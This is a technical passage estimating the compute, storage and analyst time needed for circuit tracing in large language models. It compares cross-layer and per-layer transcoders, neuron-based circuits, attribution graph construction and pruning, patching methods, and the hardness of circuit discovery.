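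The project also filled about 20 pebibytes of disk (a pebibyte is about 13% more than a petabyte). Storing 8 billion tokens from a single point in one layer of the 9B model took about 100 TiB, at four bytes per number. The release includes over 2,000 sparse autoencoders because Lieberum and colleagues trained several versions for each location, with different numbers of active features. A developer who trained several versions of the reference model's CLT would need 4.5 million H100-hours for each one.

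Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The reference model's CLT has nearly 100 times as many parameters. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists sparse autoencoders and per-layer transcoders for every layer of every size, but CLTs only for the two smallest models.

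The largest CLT with published details is still Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic hasn't published that model's depth or width, so the formula can't be applied to it. Its reconstruction error suggests that larger models need much larger dictionaries. On an 18-layer research model, a CLT with 10 million features and about 3 billion training tokens left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The Haiku CLT had three times the features and five times the training tokens, but left 21.7% unexplained. If that pattern continues, 100 million features may be too few for a frontier-size model.

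Even the CLT, the better of the two, is far from a full substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The original model was right but not very confident on these prompts, which makes the test harder. In an attribution graph, error nodes represent the difference between the CLT's predictions and the MLPs' actual outputs.

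In 2026 the number of public suites grew more than the size of the models they covered. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models from Alibaba. The largest models are a dense 27B model, with about 80,000 features in each of its 64 layers, and a 30B mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The release adds dictionaries four times as wide for the mixture of experts to capture finer features, so a model that takes little compute to run may still need a large dictionary.

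These dictionaries are sparse autoencoders, which are less suitable for attribution graphs than transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits in Qwen-3 models with existing per-layer transcoders, so it did not need to train new dictionaries.

An individual developer can also train dictionaries for every layer of a mid-sized model if they cover only a narrow range of text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains sparse autoencoders for all 64 layers of a 27B model, each trained on only 110 million tokens of coding data. By the same counting rule, training all 64 takes about 10 H100-hours of arithmetic, and running the model takes about three more. According to the model card, earlier checkpoints, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final ones, so the additional training on code seems to have made the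 dictionaries worse on that text.

The suites above cover models of up to about 30 billion parameters. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for generating code, reports that the largest open models reach 2.4 trillion parameters in total, with 95 billion active per token.

### Ways to reduce the bill

The table shows what some of the alternatives would require on the reference model, assuming 16 billion training tokens in every case and one million features in each layer that the dictionary covers.

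| Dictionary for the reference model | Parameters | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| CLT on all layers | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 4.5 million |
| The same CLT with ideal sparse kernels | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 89,000 |
| Per-layer transcoders on all layers | 3.3 × 10¹² | 175,000 |
| Crosscoder on four layers | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 12,000 |
| The model's own neurons | none | none |

Sparse kernels are routines that skip multiplications by zero. These make up nearly all the arithmetic in a CLT's decoders, because only a few hundred features are active on any token. The encoders still have to run in full, because the only way to tell that a feature is inactive is to compute its activity. Since the decoders make up almost all of a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that skipping inactive features' decoders could cut the FLOP by a factor of up to L/2, which is 50 on the reference model.

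Anthropic had not implemented this when it published the estimate. McDougall and colleagues did, using a version of Leo Gao's kernels, and report that the effective FLOP then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

However, a new dictionary starts with many active features, and skipping zeros is slower than ordinary multiplication until most of the features are zero. In the Llama run by Draye and colleagues, the break-even point for their dictionary's width was about 100 active features, and the number had fallen below that by a third of the way through. If the first third of a run has to use ordinary multiplication, total training time can't fall by more than a factor of three. The break-even point rises with the width of the dictionary, so a wider one could switch sooner. A developer could also avoid the wait by fixing the number of active features from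 the start.

Sparse kernels also lose a little training signal. Anthropic's activation function gives some inactive features a gradient, which helps them become active again, and a kernel that skips inactive features discards that gradient. Ameisen and colleagues think this may not matter but hadn't tested it. Sparse kernels also leave the memory requirement unchanged, so holding the reference model's CLT would still take about 16,700 H100s. If arithmetic were the only limit, those GPUs would finish training in five hours, but in practice they would spend most of their time moving data.

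A second saving comes from building a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones, which train faster and in parallel. Joining them all gives many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often contain nearly the same feature. McDougall and colleagues therefore work upwards from the first layer, and each time they choose a feature, they remove the most similar ones in later layers. They then train the combined dictionary further, gradually lowering the number of active features.

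The decoder vectors of a dictionary built this way stayed fairly similar to their starting values, which the paper interprets as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations. Training could also have stopped at a solution near those values that a dictionary trained from scratch would not have reached, and the paper doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

Developers who update a model can sometimes keep its dictionary. McDougall and colleagues first trained dictionaries on the base versions of Gemma 3, then fine-tuned them on conversations for the chat versions. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most features survive this step. The approach is likely to miss concepts that only the new version has, which may be the ones an auditor wants to find. It also works only between versions descended from the same trained weights, because a model trained from scratch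 arranges its internal activity differently and the old features' directions would be meaningless in it.

The most direct way to reduce the compute needed is to cover only some layers. For every Gemma 3 size, McDougall and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features describe the activity of several layers at once, on four layers between 25% and 85% of the way up the model. Such a dictionary is enough to detect a known concept, like Texas, in the middle of the model. It can't provide a complete attribution graph, because most of the MLPs in the chain of computations that produced the concept have no features.

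### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders cover every layer. Each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so the whole set has 2 × F × d parameters. A CLT with the same number of features has (1 + L/2)/2 times as many parameters, which is 25.5 times as many on the reference model.

Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that, at equal training cost, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some metrics and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. A model often strengthens the same concept over several layers. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for it at each layer, whereas a CLT can learn it once and write it to all those layers, so it needs fewer features in total.

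This also makes the graphs shorter. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to ...", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive features representing Copenhagen. The CLT graph reduced them to features in the first layer. In another pair of graphs, for an analogy about capitals, paths from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues saw the same difference on Gemma 3 1B, where fewer CLT features accounted for any given share of the influence on the answer. A shorter graph takes less time to analyze, which may offset some of the extra training cost.

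Shorter paths also have fewer places where a trace can break. If one of the seven Copenhagen features were missing, the analyst could not follow the path back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features without passing through an error node. On one example prompt, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders scored 0.37.

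Those scores compare dictionaries with 10 million features each, so the CLT cost more to train, by a factor of about five on an 18-layer model. The finding about equal cost also appears to rest mainly on that model. To match the per-layer transcoders at equal cost, a CLT would have to use about one twenty-fifth as many features on the reference model, compared with about a fifth on the 18-layer model. That may be possible, because a deeper model has more layers in which to repeat a concept. But nobody has published the comparison at that depth, so the claim that CLTs perform better for the same cost there is an extrapolation.

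In 2026, critics of CLTs developed a more serious objection, which is that the training target rewards shortcuts. Suppose the model derives Texas from Dallas in layer 20 and Austin from Texas in layer 60. A faithful dictionary would have a feature for each step. But a CLT could instead learn one early feature for a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which writes "Texas" to the output of layer 20 and "Austin" to the output of layer 60. The CLT would predict both outputs correctly, but its graph would show Texas playing no part in producing Austin.

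The penalty is lower for the second solution. Two separate features, each with an output vector of length 1, have a combined length of 2. One feature with both vectors has a length of √2, about 1.4, because the penalty uses the length of the joined vector. The tanh levels off, so additional outputs from an active feature add even less to the penalty. A CLT trained on a tiny hand-built network with a known two-step circuit learned a one-step version that gave the right answer on every input.

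It is harder to tell how often this happens in real language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. Ameisen and colleagues themselves describe a possible case. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph didn't show this. If it also happens in the model, they write, the CLT misrepresents the model's mechanism.

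This error is awkward for anyone using circuit analysis to learn whether a model used an intermediate step. Training rewards a CLT for leaving out steps but not for inventing them, so a graph that shows Texas as a middle step is better evidence for that step than a graph with no middle step is against one. The Texas-to-California swap on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the two-step reading of the Dallas prompt regardless of the CLT's general bias.

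A developer with enough compute to train the CLT could also train per-layer transcoders as a check, which would add about 4% to the arithmetic on the reference model. Analysts could then look for steps that appear in one graph but not the other. Per-layer transcoders also have defects, as the work on neurons shows, so if the graphs differed, only an experiment on the model itself could decide between them.

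### Using the neurons that are already there

If a model's own neurons were good enough for circuit analysis, D would be zero for every model and every new version.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that circuits made of neurons are often sparse. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activity between the singular and plural versions of the sentence by a modified gradient of the kind AttnLRP uses. This takes one backward pass, whereas the integrated gradients used in earlier work took ten.

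The highest-scoring neurons were chosen on 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. The test measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained when every other neuron was set to its average activity. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about as large, so the dictionary gave no clear advantage.

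Earlier comparisons had been less favourable to the model's own units partly because they used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues read the neurons' activity before the mixing, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also reproduced the two-step circuit of the Dallas example and could change the model's answer by altering small groups of neurons.

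These results are limited evidence against CLTs. The dictionaries in the comparison were sparse autoencoders, not transcoders of either kind, and verb agreement is a simple grammatical task. A small circuit may also be hard to read if each of its neurons has several meanings. Ameisen and colleagues had compared neurons with transcoders, switching off all neurons below a threshold, and found that both per-layer transcoders and CLTs were substantially better on all their metrics.

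Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. On Gemma 3 4B, they confirmed that keeping only the most active neurons in each layer gives poor results. They then trained a small correction, a single matrix applied to the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they learn makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

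Adding a correction of this kind to every layer of the reference model would take 100 × 16,384² ≈ 27 billion parameters, about 1/3,000 as many as the CLT has. Training them would require some compute, but little enough to repeat for each new version.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. Across 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small part of the dictionary but, in most cases, around half of all feature activity in the later layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activity rose from 58% for the 1B model to 83% for the 27B model. The dictionaries had the same width at every model size while the number of neurons grew, so part of the rise may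 be because the larger models' dictionaries had little room for other features.

The remaining features are less dependable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the same transcoder from a different random start, mostly the neuron features came back. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, the two runs shared 9,800. With a million features, which took 30 times the compute per token, they shared only 22,000. That is a poor result for the extra compute if the aim is to find units that the model itself uses, although a feature can be useful without being reproducible, and a concept might split differently in each run.

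Training does give transcoders some advantages over neurons, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to specific two-word phrases. The transcoder feature they selected was most active on the target phrase in about 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons in dense models and 20% for neurons in a Gemma 4 mixture of experts, which has many more of them. Neurons also have clear meanings mainly when they are highly active, and at moderate activity their meanings are more mixed than those of transcoder features. In attribution graphs with a practical number of active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less influence unexplained than neurons did, but some other transcoders did not.

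Neuron features are rare in the early layers, where a dictionary would add the most. A developer might train transcoders for the lower half of a model and use neurons above it. This would halve the training compute for per-layer transcoders but reduce it by less for a CLT, because early features write to the most layers. On the reference model, features in the first 50 layers have about three quarters of all the decoder vectors, so leaving out the other 50 layers would only reduce the 4.5 million H100-hours to about 3.4 million.

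## Computing the circuit behind one output

Researchers have to apply a trained dictionary to a prompt before it can explain anything. Each attribution graph then takes thousands of backward passes, compared with one for a saliency map. These passes make up most of the computation G in the formula for the cost per usable explanation.

### Building the graph

The software first runs the model forward over the prompt and records the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the normalisation denominators, which the model uses to rescale the residual stream before passing it to a layer. It then uses the transcoder's encoders to find which features are active at each position, and how strongly. Finally, it calculates the transcoder's error at each layer and position.

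The next step is to build what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. It replaces the MLPs with the active features, adds the errors back as constants, and keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. On this prompt, its output exactly matches the original model's, though it may compute that output differently.

Because the attention patterns and denominators are now constants, the input to any feature is a plain weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and token embeddings. Each edge in the graph is one term of that sum. For a source feature s and a target t,

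A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ(ℓ) · gₜ(ℓ)

Here aₛ is the activity of s, dₛ(ℓ) is the vector that s writes to the MLP output of layer ℓ, and gₜ(ℓ) is the gradient of t's input with respect to the residual stream at that layer and the position of s. The sum runs over the layers from s up to t. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the edge is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold is applied.

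Ameisen and colleagues say that the backward passes used to calculate gradients take most of the compute, and that the total grows linearly with the number of active features. Each pass starts from the target's encoder vector and works backwards through the frozen attention to every earlier layer and position. It gives the edges from all sources into that one target, so every active feature and every candidate output needs its own pass.

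### What a graph costs on the reference model

Suppose 100 features are active per token. Anthropic's largest dictionaries averaged 88 on its 18-layer research model and 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so this is towards the low end. A prompt of 100 tokens then has about 10,000 targets. A full backward pass for activations takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives

10,000 × 2 × 3.2 × 10¹¹ × 100 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

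or 21 minutes on one H100. That is 5,000 times as much as a saliency map of the same prompt, but at $10 an hour it still costs less than $4.

With 1,000 tokens instead of 100, there are ten times as many targets and each pass is ten times as long, so the computation grows a hundredfold, to 36 H100-hours. At Haiku's 235 features per token, it would take 84 H100-hours.

These figures are upper bounds, because the backward pass skips most of the model. Gradients stop at the MLP outputs, and the MLPs hold two thirds of the reference model's parameters. The pass also skips half of the attention parameters, which only help determine the attention patterns, because those patterns are frozen. That leaves a sixth of the parameters. Each pass also covers only the layers below its target, about half of them on average if the active features are spread evenly across layers. The true times could therefore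 be about a twelfth of these bounds, or 2 minutes for 100 tokens and 3 hours for 1,000.

Multiplying the gradients by the decoder vectors to get the edges adds about 0.1% to the reduced figure. Storing the edges is harder. The 100-token prompt has about 20,000 possible sources, half of them error nodes. A table of every source against every target takes 0.8 GB at four bytes per entry. For a 1,000-token prompt, the table takes 80 GB, the full memory of an H100.

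Most of those edges will never matter to the answer, so the software can skip them. The adaptive version of the algorithm starts from the outputs and finds the features that influence them most. It then computes the edges into those features, updates its influence estimates and picks the next batch, stopping at a set number of nodes. With a limit of 7,500 features, the 1,000-token graph takes at most 2.7 H100-hours, or about 13 minutes with the reductions for frozen parts. Computing time then grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than with its square.

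Until the software explores a feature, it has no edges into that feature and treats it like an error, so the shortcut misses influence that runs through several unexplored features. The shortcut may still be unavoidable for image generators, which have many more positions to cover. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, calls a backward pass for every feature infeasible and expands its graphs step by step instead.

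A full graph has an advantage over an adaptive one when a developer wants to explain several words of the same answer. The edges between features don't depend on which output the developer chose, and later tokens can't change earlier ones, so explaining another word takes only one pass for each of its candidate outputs. An adaptive graph covers mainly what mattered for one word, so the developer may have to extend it for the next.

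### Pruning

Even for short prompts a graph can have millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. The software first replaces each edge with its absolute value and divides by the total for that target, so that inputs of 3 and −1 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If A is the table of all these shares, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

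B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series ends because edges only run from lower layers to higher ones. By default, the software keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

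The graph of one acronym prompt was pruned at four thresholds. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Increasing a graph from 55 nodes to 236 raises completeness by 17 points but gives an analyst more than four times as much to read. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and other researchers use different ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used thresholds of 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, but pruned some of the graphs they show to 50%.

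The 80% is calculated from absolute values, so a feature that raises the logit for "Austin" counts the same as one that lowers it. The graph therefore does not explain 80% of the logit. Pruning happens after the backward passes, so it saves the analyst time but does not reduce computation unless the software built the graph adaptively.

### Running it in practice

Anthropic's own software is not public, but the company announced an open-source library, circuit-tracer, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025). The library's paper, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), recommends a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and up to 40 GB for larger ones. The library supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. A transcoder is often much larger than its model, so the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them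 as needed, which brings memory use close to that of the model alone.

More memory lets the library run more backward passes at once, which makes it faster. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists a default of 256 passes per batch and a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The package comes from a fork of the original code, so the original's settings may differ. The page also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

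People can also make graphs on the Neuronpedia website without installing anything. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the graph appears "a few seconds later". That roughly matches an estimate from the arithmetic, though it is not a benchmark result. For a ten-token prompt on a 2-billion-parameter model, 7,500 backward passes take at most 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 0.6 seconds on an H100, and loading and pruning take extra time.

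The reference model would not fit into this setup because Hanna and colleagues' library is designed for a model on a single GPU, and the reference model's weights alone fill eight. To find the active features, the software also has to run all 100 million encoders, which take up 3.3 TB. The arithmetic takes less than a second for 100 tokens, but reading the encoders from disk at 10 GB per second takes five and a half minutes, which may be longer than the backward passes take. A developer would want to process many prompts together so that each encoder is loaded only once. The decoders are less of a problem because only those of active features are needed, about 16 GB for the 100-token prompt.

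### Testing the graph

Each intervention test takes one forward pass. On the reference model, that is 0.13 seconds of H100 time for 100 tokens, so a hundred tests take 13 seconds. The tests take far less compute than the graph, but the experimenter has several choices to make.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding to its output at each of them can count its effect twice. If the MLP in layer 3 reads what the MLP in layer 2 wrote, a change in layer 2 already alters layer 3 before any intervention there. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, fix them over a range of layers, and let the model run freely only after that range. But this blocks knock-on effects inside the range, so the size of the measured effect depends on where the range ends. In the acronym case study, they chose the end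 layer that gave the largest effect on the output.

The strength of the change also matters. Reversing the activity of a "say _A" group barely affected the acronym, but multiplying the activity by −5 had a larger effect. When Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4, set the "California" features to 10 times their original activity, and limited the change to layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). Ameisen and colleagues describe their own choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and suspect that large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

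Trying 10 supernodes at 5 strengths and 100 end layers takes 5,000 forward passes, or 11 minutes on the reference model. An experimenter can therefore easily search for settings that produce a positive result, and a result found that way is weaker evidence. The swap to "Sacramento" is less open to this objection, because random damage to the model is unlikely to produce that answer.

A more systematic test is to switch off every feature in a graph, one at a time. For 10,000 features, this takes 21 minutes, the same as the upper bound for computing the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test for 20 prompts on their smaller model. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graph is a good but inexact guide to which connections matter.

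They also compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the differences grew with each layer. Larger dictionaries reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, yet did slightly worse on the direction of the changes and clearly worse on their size. Paying for a bigger dictionary therefore may not bring the graph closer to the model's mechanism. The mismatch is more worrying for long chains of features than for short ones, and the reference model can have much longer chains than an 18-layer model.

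### Adding the attention patterns

The graph described so far takes the attention patterns as given. According to Hanna and colleagues, a 2025 extension by Kamath and colleagues, *Tracing Attention Computation*, addresses this limitation by adding sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs or the residual stream.

Attention works through many parallel units called heads, each with its own attention pattern. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a query vector from one by a key vector from the other. Both vectors are sums of contributions from features, so the score has one term for every pair of features, plus terms for errors. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, a large term might pair a feature for "needs the correct option" at the end of the prompt with one for "correct option" at the tokens after "(B)".

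If each layer of the reference model has 128 heads and 100 features are active at each layer and position, splitting every attention score in a 100-token prompt into its terms takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 2.5 seconds. But this produces some 650 billion terms, so in practice the software would have to split scores only for the heads that carry important edges. The features behind those terms then become new targets, and each needs its own backward pass.

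Most of the added compute goes to training the extra dictionary. Sparse autoencoders with a million features in each of the 100 layers would take about as much compute to train as the per-layer transcoders, or about 4% of what the CLT takes.

### Circuits made of whole components

A developer without a dictionary can still look for circuits made of the model's own heads and MLPs. The reference model has 12,900 of these components, assuming 128 heads per layer.

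Activation patching uses two prompts, such as the Dallas prompt and the same sentence about Oakland. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the second prompt. If "Austin" becomes less likely, that component carried information that distinguishes the two cities. Testing every component of the reference model takes 12,900 forward passes, or 28 minutes for prompts of 100 tokens.

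ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) automates the search for connections by removing them one at a time and discarding those that make little difference to the output. The reference model has about 83 million pairs of components in different layers. Testing all these connections on one pair of prompts would take about 3,000 H100-hours, although ACDC can skip those that lead only to components it has already discarded.

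Attribution patching replaces the separate tests with a gradient:

effect of component c ≈ (c′ − c) · ∂m/∂c

Here c is the component's output on the first prompt, c′ is its output on the second, and m measures the behaviour, for example the difference between the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento". Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. EAP-IG makes the same kind of estimate for connections between components, but averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

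| Computation on the reference model, 100 tokens | Passes | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.3 seconds |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.4 seconds |
| EAP-IG with 10 points | 12 forward, 10 backward | 3 seconds |
| Attribution graph | 10,000 partial backward | 2 to 21 minutes |
| Activation patching, every component | 12,900 forward | 28 minutes |
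| ACDC, if it tests every connection | 83 million forward | 3,000 hours |

EAP-IG can score 83 million connections in a few seconds because it measures the effect of all of them on one number, the final output. An attribution graph measures each edge by what it adds to its own target, which requires a gradient for every target. The graph's edges are exact for the local replacement model, while gradient estimates of a patch's effect are approximate and, like saliency, can miss evidence that is duplicated in the model.

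How much accuracy gradient estimates lose is harder to establish. Hanna and colleagues describe them as faster but lower in quality than switching off features one at a time. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues called the searches inefficient and the approximations inaccurate, and proposed treating the choice of connections as an optimisation problem. Yet *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) takes EAP-IG as the state of the art among methods based on interventions. The compute required by the paper's own method, CircuitLasso, grows with the number of pairs of locations under study, so whether it takes less than EAP-IG depends on how many locations a researcher includes.

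Researchers have begun to compare the methods under common conditions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, has standard tests for locating circuits, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide comparison built on it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen discovery algorithms into one library with six kinds of diagnostic. Even with shared software, small differences between methods deserve caution, because faithfulness scores can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of how the experimenter removes a component (Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues).

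For a developer, the main difference between the two kinds of circuit is how easy the result is to interpret. A component circuit needs no dictionary, but it may show only that head 40 in layer 62 matters, and one head can have many unrelated functions. It also requires a second prompt and a measure of the behaviour, whereas circuit-tracer needs just one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, says that circuits made of dictionary features allow finer-grained analysis but depend on the quality of those features.

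### Why nobody finds the smallest circuit

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit that produces an output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that the problem itself is hard. The paper calls a circuit sufficient if its neurons reproduce the network's output with all other neurons removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit within a given size limit for one input is NP-complete. No known algorithm for this problem is guaranteed to run in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

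Researchers can check a proposed circuit for one input by running it. Checking a circuit that has to work on every possible input is hard, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding one belongs to a harder class of problems. This helps explain why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network has few layers. Unless standard conjectures are false, no efficient algorithm can find it with high probability, guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the user likes in exchange for more computing time.

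A quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal and is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues define it as a circuit that is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. One way to find one is to list all the neurons and remove them from the top. The full network gives the right output and an empty one normally doesn't, so at some point in the list, removing one more neuron makes the output wrong. A binary search finds such a point. The reference model has about 6.6 million neurons, so the search takes 23 forward passes, or 3 seconds. But the resulting circuit may contain millions of neurons that don't contribute to the output.

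Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC does roughly this. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain both its successes, since quasi-minimal circuits can share some useful properties with minimal ones, and the superfluous parts in its results.

The proofs leave considerable room for approximate methods. They cover the worst case over all multi-layer perceptrons, and training might produce networks whose circuits are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For single inputs, they suggest using the solvers that engineers already apply to other NP-complete problems, often with good results. They leave open how hard it is to find a circuit, whatever its size, from which nothing more can be removed, and whether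 accepting a slightly different output would make the search easier.

Attribution graphs avoid the search. The software computes the edges between features that are already active and then applies a threshold, so its running time is predictable and the hardness results don't affect it. But those results do mean that a pruned graph may not be the smallest possible explanation.

Solving one of the tractable problems also helps check a finished graph. If an analyst chooses a small set of parts, a computer can test whether the output stays the same whichever combination of them is removed. Testing all 1,024 combinations of 10 supernodes takes about 2 minutes on the reference model, but testing the more than one million combinations of 20 takes 37 hours.

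## The analyst hours behind one explained behaviour

Computing the attribution graph for a 100-token prompt on the reference model takes 2 to 21 minutes of H100 time, but a person then needs hours to turn that graph into an explanation. Those hours are the term A in the formula for the cost per usable explanation, and buying more chips does not reduce them.

### Reading a graph

Ameisen and colleagues report that even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The analyst explores it in an interactive interface. Clicking on a feature shows short texts in which it is active, some strongly and some weakly, and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses.

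Early-layer features mostly respond to particular words and late-layer features mostly promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to label. Middle-layer features are more abstract, and the analyst may have to look at their neighbours in the graph to work out what they do. At a minute per node, labelling the 55-node acronym graph would take just under an hour and the 236-node version nearly four hours. The 1,182 features that Birardi and Paulo counted for the Dallas prompt would take about 20 hours.

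In practice, analysts look up features only as they need them. Patel and colleagues report that people who annotated 15 graphs for the circuit-tracer library grouped an average of 34 features per graph. The researchers' own graphs had around 585 features at a moderate pruning level.

A feature's label can be wrong even when the example texts look clear. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which ones activated each feature. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on the texts alone. For example, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the texts. The model uses this feature to work out that the sum ends in 5, so the wrong label hides a step in the calculation.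 Most features can't be tested on every relevant input in this way, so an analyst who confuses two similar kinds of refusal may never find out.

The analyst next groups related features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they belong in one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the answer. They might not belong together in a prompt about capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, and they call the manual step labour-intensive.

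An analyst can't always reuse the work from one prompt on the next. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

The hand-made groups contain information that the graph's influence scores lack. Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to prompts about cities in the 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 38 states when they used the features that a person had grouped in the Dallas graph, but for at most six when they chose features by influence alone. They had to use Dallas as the target every time because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand, which would take about 100 hours at two hours each.

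With the groups in place, the analyst follows the strongest paths, often backwards from the output, and forms a hypothesis. Many paths are real but uninteresting. In an addition prompt, for example, many features only mark the text as mathematical or promote numbers in general. Stopping at the first good path is also risky, because Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

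Prior expectations can also mislead analysts. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but in the graph for a couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, the graph doesn't show whether the model had not planned or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word.

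Testing a hypothesis takes little computation, but it can add a lot of reading. To swap Texas for California in the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues first had to find the California features by analysing a second graph, for Oakland. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not redraw a group to fit the result. Finally, the analyst has to decide which parts of the graph to leave out so that the written account is short enough to follow.

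### How long an explanation takes

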